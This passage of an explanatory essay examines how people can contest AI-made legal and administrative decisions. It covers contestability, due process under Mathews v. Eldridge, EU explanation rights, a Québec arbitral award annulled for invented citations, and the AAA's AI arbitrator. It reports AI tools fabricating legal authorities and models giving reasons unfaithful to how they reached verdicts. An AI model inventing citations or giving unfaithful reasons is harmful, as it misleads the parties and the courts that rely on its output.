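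In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) rank challenges by how directly they bear on the decision. Their examples are mostly systems that predict something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay. The table lists the levels from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person, who would in fact repay | Relevant facts that the system never considered |
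| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the kinds of facts the system uses | False entries in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision in some very similar case is wrong | A nearly identical case with the opposite result |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate for some very similar case is off | A fact that pushes the estimate in an implausible direction |

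They show mathematically that three standard explanation tools reach only the two lowest levels, even when the user's intuitions about the case are correct. Suppose a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have accepted someone with an income one dollar higher. If both applicants deserve the same answer, the bank has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake could be the acceptance, in which case the refusal was right. And sometimes the two deserve different answers, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

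A tool called LIME has a similar weakness. It fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case and estimates which way each fact pushes the result. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, something is probably wrong with the model, but the error may affect only other applicants. Under Huang and Grote's distinction, such findings might trigger a review if striking enough, but they couldn't overturn a decision.

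Disagreement among equally good models gives a person stronger grounds to challenge a ruling. Suppose a bank could have trained 20 equally justified models, of which 14 would refuse an applicant and 6 would accept her. Either 6 or 14 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

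Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such evidence can be enough to reverse a decision, but it usually seems better suited to triggering a review. The 30% describes the process of picking a model, and it would be the same if the bank had picked one that accepted her. It gives no reason to think the refusal is the mistake, and reversing the refusal would replace the answer most models gave with the minority's. Her case would be much stronger if 14 models accepted her and the bank happened to use one of the 6 that didn't.

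False entries in the file are better grounds for reversal. A bank may refuse an applicant because it has confused them with someone of the same name. If its model accepts the applicant when run on the corrected file, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this challenge, people need to see their data and try corrected values in the model.

A challenge based on new evidence can come closest to establishing the truth about the person. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce earlier drafts of the essay, which the software never analyzed. The software cannot weigh these drafts, so a person must decide how much they prove. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people rights to most of this information.

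In a borderline case about what a rule means, there is no hidden fact, like whether a borrower will repay, that would settle the question. Everyone may agree on the facts about the trampoline and still disagree about whether it is "landscaping". Disagreement among models can show that the question is open, but not which answer is right. The person appealing therefore also needs to see how the decision-maker read the rule and offer a better reading.

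### Making the explanation part of the decision

A different design avoids some of these problems by deriving the decision from the explanation. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built such a system to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines once and lists arguments for and against each treatment, along with each argument's strength and the conditions under which it applies. For each patient, software selects the arguments that apply and combines them with a fixed formula.

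In the simplest version, a treatment's score starts at 0.5. If the arguments for the treatment have a combined strength of 0.6 and those against it 0.2, the difference of 0.4 moves the score 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.70. If a doctor adds an objection that raises the strength of the case against it to 0.8, the score instead moves 20% of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.40. The displayed arguments faithfully explain the score because nothing else enters the calculation. A correction to a shared argument also carries over to every later patient the argument applies to, while a correction to an ordinary model's answer usually affects one case.

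However, the explanation is faithful only to the calculation. The language model still extracts the patient's details and usually chooses the strength of each argument, and the formula doesn't show why the model chose 0.6 instead of 0.4. False inputs would produce wrong results, as they did with the solver in the Chinese drug case. But a reviewer can see the questionable number or fact and change it.

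### People also write reasons afterwards

Defenders of AI judges can reply that human judges' reasons may be no more faithful than a model's. The judges in the war-crimes experiment left the apparent main influence out of their written reasons. Huang and Grote acknowledge the worry that demands for explanation hold algorithms to a higher standard than the institutions around them. If courts accept reasons that a judge writes after making a decision, it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons because they were also written afterward.

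This reply is partly right, since nobody can verify what moved a judge. But reasons can constrain a judge even if the decision came first. A judge who can't write a convincing justification may change the result, and lawyers can hold the judge to the stated reasons in the next case. A model that gives its verdict before its reasons normally has no chance to reconsider, and its reasons don't affect its next decision unless someone puts them in the prompt.

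A higher standard for models may also be reasonable because it is easier to enforce: an office can rerun a model on altered cases in an afternoon. Comparing models with people also does not excuse unsound or useless reasons. The Polish examiners could find legal errors without knowing how the models had reached their conclusions, and a family with two disqualifying facts needs to hear about both, whether a person or a model writes the letter.

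Unfaithful reasons matter most when a reviewer defers to the original decision-maker, and they can hide unequal treatment even when they are legally sound. The cyclist the warden dislikes may have no good answer to the claim that bicycles are vehicles. Her best complaint is that he let her friend ride through, but she can't make it unless she knows how he treated other people.

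## What the law requires when a machine decides about a person

The cyclist can compare her treatment with her friend's only if someone is required to tell her how the warden decided. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process binds the government, and courts still use a test from 1976 to decide how much procedure it requires. In the European Union, data protection law also binds private companies, and a leading ruling on explaining automated decisions concerns a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract.

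### The end of George Eldridge's benefits

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he had not improved. The agency disagreed and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, with full back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

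In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, called due process "flexible" and told courts to weigh three factors. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the money and work that extra safeguards would require.

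The Court thought an earlier hearing would add little. Disability decisions are usually based on medical reports, and the existing procedure already gave claimants notice, access to the evidence and a chance to reply in writing. Unlike welfare, disability benefits also don't depend on financial need, so the Court expected a temporary loss to do less harm in most cases. That was doubtful in Eldridge's case because, as Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out, the family had lost its home to foreclosure.

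The two sides could not agree on how often the agency made mistakes. Reversal rates ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after an internal review, depending on what was counted. The higher figure probably overstates the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, while the lower one leaves out anyone who was wrongly cut off and gave up.

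### The test with numbers

Suppose a model ends benefits in 10,000 cases a year, and the agency is considering whether a person should check each decision before the payments stop. Let e be the share of these decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions a reviewer would catch, H the harm from one wrong decision and R the cost of one review. Review is worth its cost when

e × c × H > R

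The figures in the table are invented. They assume that reviewers catch 60% of errors, that each error does $8,000 of harm and that a review costs $150. The last row assumes that the agency can identify the 1,000 closest cases, for instance because several models disagree about them, and that these cases include 140 of the 200 errors.

| Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions | Errors caught | Harm avoided | Cost of review |
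|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, with a 5% error rate | 500 | 300 | $2.4 million | $1.5 million |
| All 10,000, with a 2% error rate | 200 | 120 | $0.96 million | $1.5 million |
| The closest 1,000, with a 2% error rate | 200 | 84 | $0.67 million | $0.15 million |

Reviewing every case is no longer worthwhile once the model's error rate falls below about 3.1%. Reviewing only the close cases is still worthwhile, though 116 people then wrongly lose benefits. The calculation doesn't include reviewers' mistakes or the cost of benefits paid during the wait to people who are no longer entitled to them.

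The result depends heavily on the figure for harm. A figure of $8,000 roughly represents some months without income, which is reasonable if everyone appeals and gets back pay. But if 30% of the people wrongly cut off never appeal and lose $60,000 each, the average harm rises to $23,600, and reviewing all 10,000 cases is worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. An agency that has never studied the people who don't appeal could easily choose the wrong figure.

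### What the calculation leaves out

The formula can count errors only where there is a correct answer. A borderline case has no agreed answer, so an agency may count neither verdict as an error. Review then appears to have no value, even if the model's choice is nearly random. Two claimants with the same back injury and opposite results have a serious complaint about unequal treatment, but e doesn't measure it.

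Totals also don't show whether the 200 mistakes are spread evenly or fall mostly on people whose doctors write short notes. The calculation can undervalue review too, because all 10,000 decisions come from one model, and a fault that a reviewer finds in one case may affect hundreds.

People also have an interest in being heard, whether or not it changes the result. A court could count that as part of the private interest, but nobody knows how many dollars to assign to it. A test that ignored cost would be worse, though, because the money for hearings may come out of the budget for benefits. The three factors are a reasonable way to decide how much checking an agency should pay for, but not whether someone is entitled to any reasons at all.

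### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that indicated she couldn't be trusted to pay. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score indicating that her credit was very good, and said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

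The data protection authority ordered the company to explain CK's score. The company sued, arguing that it could refuse to say more because of a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told CK enough. She sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

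The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required, and the Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and an explanation is required even when the system is complex.

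The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, even if it gave CK a different one. A company that uses a language model could find this hard, because the model's written reasons may not be what produced the verdict. But the company can at least describe the data, instructions and rules it gave the model, and test which changes would have altered the result.

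The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have produced a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a company could choose one that suits it. But a national court could read the phrase "the extent to which a variation" as requiring more than one example. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, finds technical methods for generating explanations inadequate. It argues for a broad reading of "explanation" and for systems whose decisions people can justify.

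The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still never see the formula, but a judge who has both the formula and the explanation can check whether they match.

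### Which European rules apply now

CK's right to an explanation supports another right under the GDPR. Article 22 generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

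The right to contest is central to Article 22, but Freiesleben and colleagues cite legal scholars who call it "barely articulated". The article doesn't specify who should review the decision, how thoroughly or by when. Another weakness is that it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt these rights will be effective, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside them. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, closed one gap. According to *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it.

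Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when the system doesn't decide alone, such as when an official acts on a model's recommendation. But the article gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide for the explanation.

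| Provision | Decisions it covers | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least the same decisions | Explanation of the procedure and principles applied | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper, probably with little effect yet |
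| AI Act, Chapter III, Sections 1–3 | Made with high-risk systems | Duties such as logging and human oversight | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for the listed systems |

The high-risk list, Annex III of the act, covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and the administration of justice, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the chapter that classifies these systems as high-risk and regulates them. It did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter and still applies from the act's general starting date of August 2, 2026.

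A right to an explanation of high-risk systems is hard to use before the rules for classifying those systems apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that in practice the right will follow the later timetable. That reading seems more likely, though a claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name. Some people may wait even longer, because the act will cover systems already in use in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

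Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed to loosen it, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft of the member states' position had dropped the change. The member states agreed their final position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it still has to go through negotiations between the EU institutions. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations end. Social media users also have separate rights under the EU's Digital Services Act.

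### What reasons are for

A duty to give reasons should help the person decide what to do next. The Court of Justice relied on this purpose when it said that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise argues that an Article 86 explanation must let people recognise a violation of their rights and react to it.

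If a model's verdict might differ on another run, an agency giving good guidance would probably tell the person that the case was close. Suppose an agency refuses a disability claim because the medical report is two years old, but the model accepted the same report in 4 of 11 runs. The claimant would want to know that, since it suggests that an appeal is worth trying. Review catches the most errors for its cost in these close cases, so an agency worried about too many appeals could send them to a human reviewer before writing to the claimant.

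Telling a claimant that their case is clear is riskier than telling them it is borderline, because identical verdicts don't show that a case is clear. An agency should therefore test a case with different wording and different models before describing it as clear. A claimant whom the system refuses every time should have the same right to appeal as one whose verdicts differ.

Having to give reasons is also supposed to constrain decision-makers, who may notice while writing their reasons that they don't hold up. A model can write sound reasons for either side, so the requirement has to constrain the office that runs it. If the office refuses one claimant because of a two-year-old report, it should be able to find every claimant whose equally old report it accepted, and either explain the difference or correct it. Software can search for such cases far more easily than a court can search its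 judges' past rulings.

Finally, reasons make review possible, and a model's reasons need to be backed by a stored record. A reviewer needs the file exactly as the model received it, including any rules or documents the software looked up, along with the full prompt, the model version and its settings. The record should also contain every run and any change a person made afterwards. If some runs could be left out, an office could run a case five times and keep only the answer it prefers.

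Running the case again cannot replace this record. If a model refuses a claim in 60% of runs, a new run will contradict a refusal 40% of the time, whether or not the refusal was right. And if the provider has since replaced the model, a reviewer can learn little about the old verdict from the new one.

The AI Act's logging rules, which are among those postponed, require the organisation using a system to keep its logs for at least six months. That could be far too short, since more than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the answer from the Court of Justice. But the logs contain personal data, and the GDPR limits how long an organisation may store it. A sensible minimum would be the time allowed for appealing plus the length of any appeal.

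### Whether people think a machine is fair

People may reject a decision from a machine even if the procedure meets every legal requirement. The legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in their 2022 article *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In two experiments, people read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

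People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. But a hearing and an interpretable decision made the AI judge seem fairer, and in some conditions they made an AI proceeding seem at least as fair as a human one. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the party could speak or whether the judge understood them. The gap could therefore shrink as people come to think that AI judges are accurate.

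In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues also found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and that trust in an algorithmic judge was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

These experiments measure how people react to a hypothetical case, and someone who has just lost their income may react differently. They also can't show that a procedure is actually fair. A fluent explanation could make people more satisfied with a decision even if the explanation had nothing to do with how the model reached it. GPT-4.1's failed procurement judgment initially looked legitimate to professional examiners, so most claimants would probably have accepted it. An agency that judged its letters by how fair people found them would have a reason to make them persuasive rather than accurate.

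### Could AI make agencies easier to check?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make government easier to check. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American courts have responded by reviewing procedure more than substance, but the procedure has grown so much that it is hard to follow too. In one of Caputo's examples, an agency took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

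Caputo thinks AI could make such records easier to understand by translating technical material and finding the assumptions a conclusion depends on. In an individual appeal, if the agency opened its records with the names removed, a claimant's lawyer might ask a model to find every past decision about the same injury and list the ones that went the other way. Few claimants could pay anyone to do that at present.

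US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes three legal changes to govern these uses. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. It would have to follow a new legal procedure when an update to a model effectively changed the rule the model applies. Courts, which once deferred to agencies' expertise, would instead defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

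The dossier is the easiest to support, since reviewers need most of that information anyway. Each case would also need its own record, because a general description of a system doesn't include which documents from Eldridge's file the model received.

It is harder to say when an update changes the rule. Suppose a new version agrees with the old one on 98% of 10,000 past claims, so that 200 people would have got a different answer. If nearly all 200 went from acceptance to refusal, the agency has in effect tightened its rule. If the changes split evenly between the two directions and follow no pattern, the update is more like assigning the cases to a different judge. An agency would have to rerun old cases and check the direction of the changes to know which had happened. It would have to do the same after editing a prompt, since even altered punctuation has changed verdicts.

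Caputo acknowledges that the technology may not develop as the proposal needs, that politics may not allow the proposal, and that agencies and courts may not be able to carry it out well. The checking model may also share the faults of the model it checks, or miss them, as GPT-4o did when it gave high marks to three failed judgments.

Deference to audits raises the most serious problem for appeals. An audit can supply the error rate used in the *Mathews* test, and one good audit may be more useful than thousands of hurried reviews. But a finding that a system is right 98% of the time does not show whether a particular claimant is in the other 2%. Courts could reasonably defer to an audit when someone challenges the system as a whole, but a reviewer should still examine the file and decide the case afresh when someone disputes their own result.

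## An AI-written award annulled in Québec, and an AI arbitrator in the United States

People who agree to arbitration hire a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, whose ruling (an award) binds them much as a court judgment would. They give up most of their right to have a court re-examine the law or the facts, so a mistake the arbitrator copied from a language model can be very hard to correct. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court nevertheless annulled an award because the arbitrator had cited legal authorities that don't exist. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, describes it as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

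### A claim that came too late

Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation and care for adults, signed two contracts with a Montréal health authority in August 2019. Its first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman said it had kept beds available in the meantime and that the authority owed it about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. The authority refused to pay, and on November 3, 2021, it told Osman the refusal was final.

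The contracts incorporated a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, an association that represents businesses like Osman. That agreement allowed 90 days to dispute a refusal in writing, and only the written consent of both ARIHQ and the authority could extend the deadline. ARIHQ sent its notice on August 1, 2024, which the authority calculated was two and a half years late.

ARIHQ and Osman replied that the 90-day clause was void. The Civil Code of Québec doesn't let a contract change the time a person has to sue, which is three years for breach of contract. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025. On August 8 he upheld the clause and dismissed the claim, without deciding whether the authority owed Osman anything. The case seems to have been borderline, since another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way.

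### Why the court would not correct an error of law

ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the first, that enforcing the 90-day clause was contrary to public policy.

A Québec court can annul an award only for a reason on a closed list, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a breach of the arbitration procedure or a result contrary to public policy. The list doesn't include an error of law, even about a provision as important as the one on limitation periods. Sheehan quoted an earlier ruling that protects even a decision that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous".

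The justification is that the parties chose this decision-maker and agreed in advance that the award would be final. If courts could redo the legal analysis, many losing parties would ask them to, and arbitration would become an expensive first stage of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court of Canada has also said that such review would treat arbitration as an inferior form of justice. But without that review, two businesses with the same dispute can get opposite awards, and neither can have its award annulled for that inconsistency.

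Sheehan also thought the result was compatible with existing law. In 2012 Québec's Court of Appeal had upheld a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. The court reasoned that the contractor had no right to sue until it gave notice, so the clause didn't shorten any limitation period. Jeanniot had relied on a different theory, that parties can agree to forfeit a right if they miss a deadline. In Québec, though, forfeiture apparently has to come from a statute. He therefore used doubtful reasoning to reach a defensible result, and didn't cite the real precedent that supported it.

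### The authorities that did not exist

The second ground succeeded. Jeanniot had quoted an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand that could not be found. He had also cited three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that Québec's legal information service confirmed was fictitious. A real tribunal decision had a similar number, but its 30-day deadline came from the Labour Code, not a contract. The law firm Gowling WLG counts that decision as a sixth faulty authority. Jeanniot cited no other authorities to support his own analysis.

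The health authority objected that using AI isn't on the closed list of reasons for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but the list does include a breach of the arbitration procedure. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from ten names, and once they chose Jeanniot, they were entitled to a decision by him. Sheehan also treated writing reasons as part of deciding, because writing them can expose a mistaken first impression. An arbitrator may use research assistants and clerks, but they may not take over the reasoning.

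Sheehan concluded from the invented citations that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He didn't require expert evidence that AI had been involved. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator could still find that the claim came too late. The commentaries by Mayer Brown and Gowling WLG mention no appeal.

The evidence that Jeanniot was careless is overwhelming, but the evidence that he delegated the decision to AI is weaker. He told the journal Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he didn't check. If so, he had already made his decision when he used the tool, but the fake citations can't confirm that order or rule it out. Sheehan thought that checking them might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. That is possible, but a proper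 search might also have turned up the 2012 ruling and made him more confident.

The award might have survived a broader review. Sheehan noted that a court hearing an ordinary appeal could uphold an error-free decision despite a procedural breach. A court that may review only procedure can't excuse a breach because the result was sound, and it can't correct a bad result reached by the proper procedure.

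### If every citation had been real

Suppose instead that Jeanniot had asked a model to decide the case, and it had written a fluent award against Osman that cited the 2012 ruling correctly. Suppose also that it would have ruled for Osman in 9 of 20 runs. Osman would have a good complaint that the award was arbitrary, but probably no remedy.

Sheehan's rule against delegation doesn't depend on whether the citations are real, so Osman could in principle still win if it proved that the model had made the decision. But it would have little evidence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. An arbitrator's deliberations are secret, and Osman wouldn't know which model or prompt to test. Even if it could repeat the runs, the 9-to-11 split would mainly show that the legal question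 was close, and a court can't reconsider that question. As models invent fewer citations, parties will find it harder to discover delegation, but the verdicts in close cases may be no less arbitrary.

Commentators disagree about when an arbitrator's use of AI justifies annulling an award. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, says that using AI to draft the award would not by itself have justified annulment if Jeanniot had verified the authorities. That seems right for an arbitrator who has already reached a decision and wants help writing it up. It is too lenient if the model made the decision, because someone can confirm that a case exists without asking whether it settles the dispute.

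In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Blake (2026) takes the stricter view that decision-makers should not use AI in their reasons at all. A complete ban is clearer than a rule that allows help but not delegation, but it is no easier to enforce when the text contains no obvious mistakes.

Québec's courts have since adopted guidelines for their judges. Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* that AI may help with some supporting tasks but may not replace reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft their reasons. Under that rule, Jeanniot's request for extra authorities would be suspect even as he describes it. But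 the guidelines are for judges, and private arbitrators have their own professional guidance.

The answer could differ in other countries. According to Mayer Brown, French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, so proof that a model had decided the case could be enough to annul the award. In England, the losing party would also have to show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. The 9-to-11 split could help show this, if the party somehow obtained the prompt.

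Under English law, a party may also lose the right to object later to an *opponent's* invented citation if it could have found the problem with reasonable diligence. That rule wouldn't have barred a complaint like Osman's, since the arbitrator introduced the citations in the award itself.

### An AI arbitrator that both sides accept

Jeanniot's use of AI breached the procedure because the parties had never agreed to let a model decide. If they had, there would be "very limited room" to annul the award, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, offers a service based on such an agreement. It announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that the service was open from November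 3, 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. If either side refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

The association advertises "100% Human Judgment" on its *AI Arbitrator* page and says there that the tool doesn't decide cases on its own. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, both parties consent to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises if necessary and signs. The rules better describe what the parties are accepting, which is a human decision that starts from a complete draft.

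The table shows how each stage contributes to the five elements of fair procedure (notice, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and review).

| Stage | What happens | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The claimant outlines the dispute, and the other side has 10 business days to agree and respond | Notice | The first outline can be brief |
| Submissions | Each side files arguments and evidence and can answer the other | A hearing in writing | Nobody can question a witness |
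| Summaries | The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties comment | A check that the AI understood them | The parties don't see its analysis of the key issues |
| Appointment | The AI picks a human arbitrator, who must disclose any conflict of interest | An impartial decision-maker | The parties can object but don't choose |
| Drafting | The AI analyses the issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award | Reasons | The rules require only "brief reasoning" |
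| Signing | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft | A check before the award is final | The parties don't see the draft or the changes |

Checking the summaries is the most useful safeguard for the parties. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) reports that Svetlana Gitman, an official at the association, said people often feel a judge or arbitrator hasn't properly understood their evidence or arguments. A builder who sees that the AI has confused two invoices can say so before the error affects the outcome. But the AI could summarise both invoices correctly and still give one far too much weight, and the builder would learn of that only from the final award.

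The rules also require the AI and the human arbitrator to consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. This should make a problem like Jeanniot's easier to catch, because a case that neither side cited would stand out. The restriction doesn't help if one side's lawyer submits an invented case and nobody checks it.

The human's check comes before the award and isn't an appeal. Once the award is final, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. They can request copies of case documents, except those the association considers privileged or confidential. A losing party would therefore struggle to find out whether the arbitrator had rewritten the draft or approved it unread. Parties who find this too risky can agree at the start that the award will be advisory.

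The association could give both sides the AI's draft after the award. Losing parties would no doubt search it for grounds to sue, and arbitrators might feel less free to change their minds. But comparing the draft with the award is one of the few ways to check that the award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion, which is what the secrecy of deliberations is meant to ensure in Québec. Comparing them in a confidential audit instead would provide much of the benefit with less litigation.

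### Training, cost and use

Mayer Brown reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The association's leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) claims that the system "reflects real arbitrator logic". Past awards are good evidence of how arbitrators write and what they usually decide, but less reliable evidence of the right answer, because courts seldom correct legal errors in awards. If arbitrators misread a common clause for years, the training data probably contain the misreading but no later ruling correcting it.

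A claim or counterclaim costs $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The association claims that cases cost 35–45% less than usual and finish 20–25% sooner. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which it published in October 2025, before the launch, gave almost the same figures and attributed them to "early testing". The tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the October figures can't describe completed cases. The association's pages don't give the number of tests or explain the comparison.

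A modest saving in time is plausible, because the parties' lawyers spend most of the timetable writing submissions, and drafting the award faster doesn't shorten that work. The initial response and the three main rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks, while the award is due within five business days after the deadline for comments on the summaries.

Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers interested in the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it. Another obstacle is that parties must consent after a dispute has begun, and a party that owes money may be in no hurry to resolve it. In a survey by the association, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who didn't. Experience may have increased their trust, but people who already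 trusted AI were also more likely to use it.

The association now also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one side's submission. It could encourage settlements by showing a party that its case is weak. But a lawyer could also use it to test several versions of an argument and file whichever does best, which is the same "prompt shopping" that worries critics of judges' use of chatbots.

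The association's pages on the AI arbitrator give no figures on how often the system reaches the same result when it runs again on the same file, or how often the human arbitrator changes the draft.

### Does the human correct the draft?

The association says it trains arbitrators to review the AI's work and makes them responsible for catching its errors. There is plenty of evidence that responsibility alone isn't enough. Jeanniot was responsible for his award. According to Lee, the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Québec judge had issued a decision that cited fake cases. In a Kansas lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes, a court penalised all five lawyers on one side over two briefs with at least eleven errors from unverified AI output. In California, a court penalised a supervising partner who had never read the brief his associate prepared with an AI tool.

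These cases show that professionals sometimes sign AI drafts without checking them, even when their reputations are at stake. They don't show how often this happens, because a lawyer who finds and deletes an invented case doesn't make the news. Most of the errors are ones that anyone can confirm by looking up a citation, and a reviewer who misses those will probably miss subtler errors too. The examiners of the Polish procurement judgments did find subtler errors, but that was their task.

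Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* sensibly argues that human review works only if arbitrators examine the underlying case and don't simply follow the AI's output. That takes time. If $1,500 of the $2,500 goes to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour, it pays for less than four hours to read both sides' documents, check the law and revise the draft. That may be plenty for a simple dispute over one invoice, but it is very little for a thick file of plans and contracts.

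Publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome would help, but the figure would be ambiguous. A 5% reversal rate could mean that 5% of drafts were wrong and the arbitrators caught them all, or that 30% were wrong and they caught one in six. To tell the difference, the association could have some arbitrators decide old cases without seeing the draft. Suppose they disagree with the AI in 25% of cases, while similar arbitrators who see the draft reverse it in only 5%. The draft would then have changed the result in about one case in five. A panel of experts could judge whether the changes were for the better, at least in cases with a clear answer.

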